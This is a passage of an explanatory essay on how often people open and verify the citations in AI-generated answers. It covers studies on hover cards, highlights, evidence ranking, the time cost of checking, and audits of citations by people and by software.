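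A click shows that someone opened a page, not that they found the relevant passage or compared it with the claim. They may have wanted to buy something or read more. Someone who doesn't click may already know the answer, check it with another search, or not care enough to check. Pew's figure also covers every kind of search, so it is weak evidence of how often people check a claim that matters to them.

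People rarely click citations, even when they have a reason to check them. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked a tiny sample of 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine chat systems. ChatGPT's references got the most attention, with a hover rate of about 22% and a click rate of about 12%. Average satisfaction was mostly above 4 out of 5.

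In *Seeing to Think?*, He and Liu (2026) had 372 people write a short essay on a policy question with help from an AI search assistant. Each essay had to cite at least four sources, and the assistant showed about 26 citations per person. One group could hover over a citation to see a card with the source's title, website and a snippet of text. On average, they put 5.4 citations in their essays but opened a source only 1.2 times, so they must have cited most of their sources without opening them.

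The group whose source details were in a collapsed list opened sources 4.5 times on average and spent 69 seconds reading them, compared with 23 seconds for the hover group. *Not All Transparency Is Equal* (He and Liu, 2025) reports a similar difference among 394 people, with 0.85 clicks per person for the collapsed list and 0.32 for hover cards. A preview may satisfy people who would otherwise open the page. This is fine if the preview contains the evidence, but one that only matches the topic could falsely reassure them.

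Showing sources in a sidebar beside the text had mixed effects. In the 2026 experiment, a language model scored the essays for critical thinking. Compared with the collapsed list, the sidebar changed the overall score by roughly

−0.36 + 0.02 × number of citations shown

so it helped only above about 18 citations. The rounded coefficients make that threshold imprecise, but a display that suits a long research report may be a distraction in a short answer.

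### Whether people who check find the errors

In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested how well people detect errors once they look at the evidence. They gave 162 people AI-generated answers to questions about three conservation news articles, such as where a study took place or what it found. About 30% of the answers were wrong. One group had the full article as a PDF, one had the three paragraphs a search program ranked most relevant, and one had an AI-written explanation.

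Irons and colleagues reported overall accuracy and how often people accepted an answer. From these, one can estimate *d*, the share of wrong answers that people caught. Correct answers that people accepted count equally towards both figures, so they cancel:

accuracy − acceptance = 0.3*d* − 0.3(1 − *d*) = 0.3(2*d* − 1)

| Evidence shown | Seconds per answer | Accuracy | Answers accepted | Wrong answers caught (estimate) |
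|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 | 85.7% | 71.5% | 74% |
| Three paragraphs | 33.0 | 83.1% | 64.7% | 81% |
| AI explanation | 25.4 | 80.8% | 86.5% | 40% |

The differences in overall accuracy were not statistically significant, but the groups differed greatly in how many errors they caught. The group with AI explanations did well overall because it accepted nearly every answer and most were correct. However, the test put explanations at a disadvantage because the prompt told the model to justify every answer, including the wrong ones. Explanations that gave the case for and against each answer might do better.

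Retrieved paragraphs cut the time people took by 28% without a clear loss of accuracy. The paragraphs may work less well for answers that combine information. On lists and summaries, people with the full article were the most accurate, although their lead over the paragraph group was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The researchers excluded responses where people appeared not to have used the evidence, so the results describe people who check it.

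Highlighting can make people faster at checking answers but more likely to accept wrong ones. In *HoT* (2025), 63 students judged answers to arithmetic and reading questions, with or without coloured highlights that linked the model's reasoning to facts in the question. The highlights served a similar purpose to citations, though they didn't point to outside documents. They cut the average time from 62 to 47 seconds and raised accuracy on correct answers from 78.8% to 84.5%, but lowered accuracy on wrong answers from 72.2% to 54.8%, barely better than guessing.

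If *p* is the share of answers that are correct, highlights improve overall accuracy only when

5.66*p* > 17.38(1 − *p*), or *p* > 0.75

A system that is right 90% of the time would pass this test, but its users would still miss more of its errors. Someone checking a medical answer probably cares more about catching those errors than about approving correct answers quickly.

The paragraphs may have done better because they supplied evidence and left the judgement to the reader, while the highlights and explanations also suggested that the answer was right. Earlier work by Kim and colleagues is consistent with this. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) summarises that work as finding that explanations made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers, while sources reduced their reliance on incorrect ones. Citations can therefore help readers, even though their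 mere presence also increases trust.

The choice and order of passages matter too. In *User-Centric Evidence Ranking for Attribution and Fact Verification* (2026), five computer science students checked 100 claims. When they could reveal sentences one at a time, with the most useful first, they reached the right verdict on 94% of claims after reading an average of 2.5 sentences. With a fixed set of sentences, they read 3.9 on average and were right on 74%. Most of the gap came from claims they couldn't decide, probably because the fixed set lacked the necessary evidence. Five students are too few to measure the benefit precisely.

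Other displays bring the evidence closer to the answer. *HANSEL* (2026) reports that interactive views of the evidence helped people verify a web agent's answers faster and with less effort. The time comparison covers only the 88 trials with correct final answers, so it doesn't show whether people missed fewer errors. In *Attribution Gradients* (2025), readers could expand a citation to see an excerpt, then expand the excerpt's own citations. These readers wrote substantially better revisions of AI-generated claims than people using a chat tool for papers, with similar effort.

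Making readers more sceptical may not change what they do. Martin-Boyle and colleagues tested a display that marked unsupported claims in an AI answer and points the answer had left out. Twenty-six researchers and engineers at NASA edited AI-written text with this display and with ordinary citations. They trusted the model less with the new display (3.68 against 4.22 out of 7) but kept about as much of the AI's text. Over half mentioned the time limit of roughly 20 minutes per task, and one said it had made them depend on the AI more.

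### What checking costs

Suppose a report has 40 citations and each takes two minutes to check. Checking them all takes 80 minutes, which could easily cancel the time saved by having a model write the report.

Readers spend much of that time searching. *SemanticCite* (2025) points out that a citation to a whole paper forces readers to stop reading, find the paper and look through it for the relevant passage. In this invented example, the reader spends 30 seconds of the two minutes finding the document, 60 finding the passage and 30 comparing it with the claim.

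| What the report provides | Time to check 40 citations |
|---|---|
| Exact titles, except four altered ones that each take five extra minutes to trace | 100 minutes |
| Exact titles | 80 minutes |
| Working links to the documents | 60 minutes |
| Working links to the exact passages | 20 minutes |

An exact title mainly prevents long, fruitless searches. A passage link saves more, because it removes both searches and leaves only the comparison.

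Real savings may be smaller. The 28% reduction that Irons and colleagues measured would cut 80 minutes to about 58. Their participants had short articles and could use the same one for five answers, so they had little searching to avoid. Passage links should save more time in a 200-page report, but a reader who sees only the linked passage can miss a qualification elsewhere in the document.

Readers can also check a sample. If 8 of the 40 citations are bad, a rate slightly better than that of the best research agent described earlier, a random 10 will include at least one bad citation with probability

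1 − (32 × 31 × … × 23) ÷ (40 × 39 × … × 31) ≈ 0.92

Checking a sample of ten citations at two minutes each takes 20 minutes. This is a good way to find out whether a report is careless, but on average the sample would contain only two of the eight bad citations. A reader who depends on a particular claim still has to check that claim's source.

### Checks by other people and by software

Citations can help people who never open them if someone else does. If a public report has 10,000 readers and 1% of them check a source, 100 people have a chance to find a mistake and tell the others. Outsiders exposed the problems in KPMG's report this way. Citations also let editors require corrections to bad references before publication and let researchers measure errors across a field. Zhao and colleagues could estimate the number of invented references in millions of papers only because those papers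 listed their sources.

Some automatic checks are easy to run. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* found that 28.6% of references were correct before filtering, and 88.9% were correct after the researchers kept only those that the same model repeated when asked again. Like agreement between models, repetition is evidence only that the reference exists.

Software is less reliable at finding misused sources. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) describes a test with 45 citation errors planted in astrophysics papers and 45 in machine-learning papers. A system that retrieves every cited paper found 46.7% of the astrophysics errors, and no other system found more than 26.7% of them. Three language models without search tools found 16.7% of the errors in astrophysics and 47.4% in machine learning, partly because they knew the machine-learning literature better. An audit that relies on a model's memory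 may therefore work worst in unfamiliar fields, where readers also need the most help.

The case for outside checking is strongest for published work. A chatbot's answer usually has one reader and no editor. Researchers can audit a sample of these answers and the company can improve its system, but that doesn't help someone who has already acted on a wrong answer. To protect readers, the software has to check the citations before it displays the answer, and mark or remove the claims it can't support.
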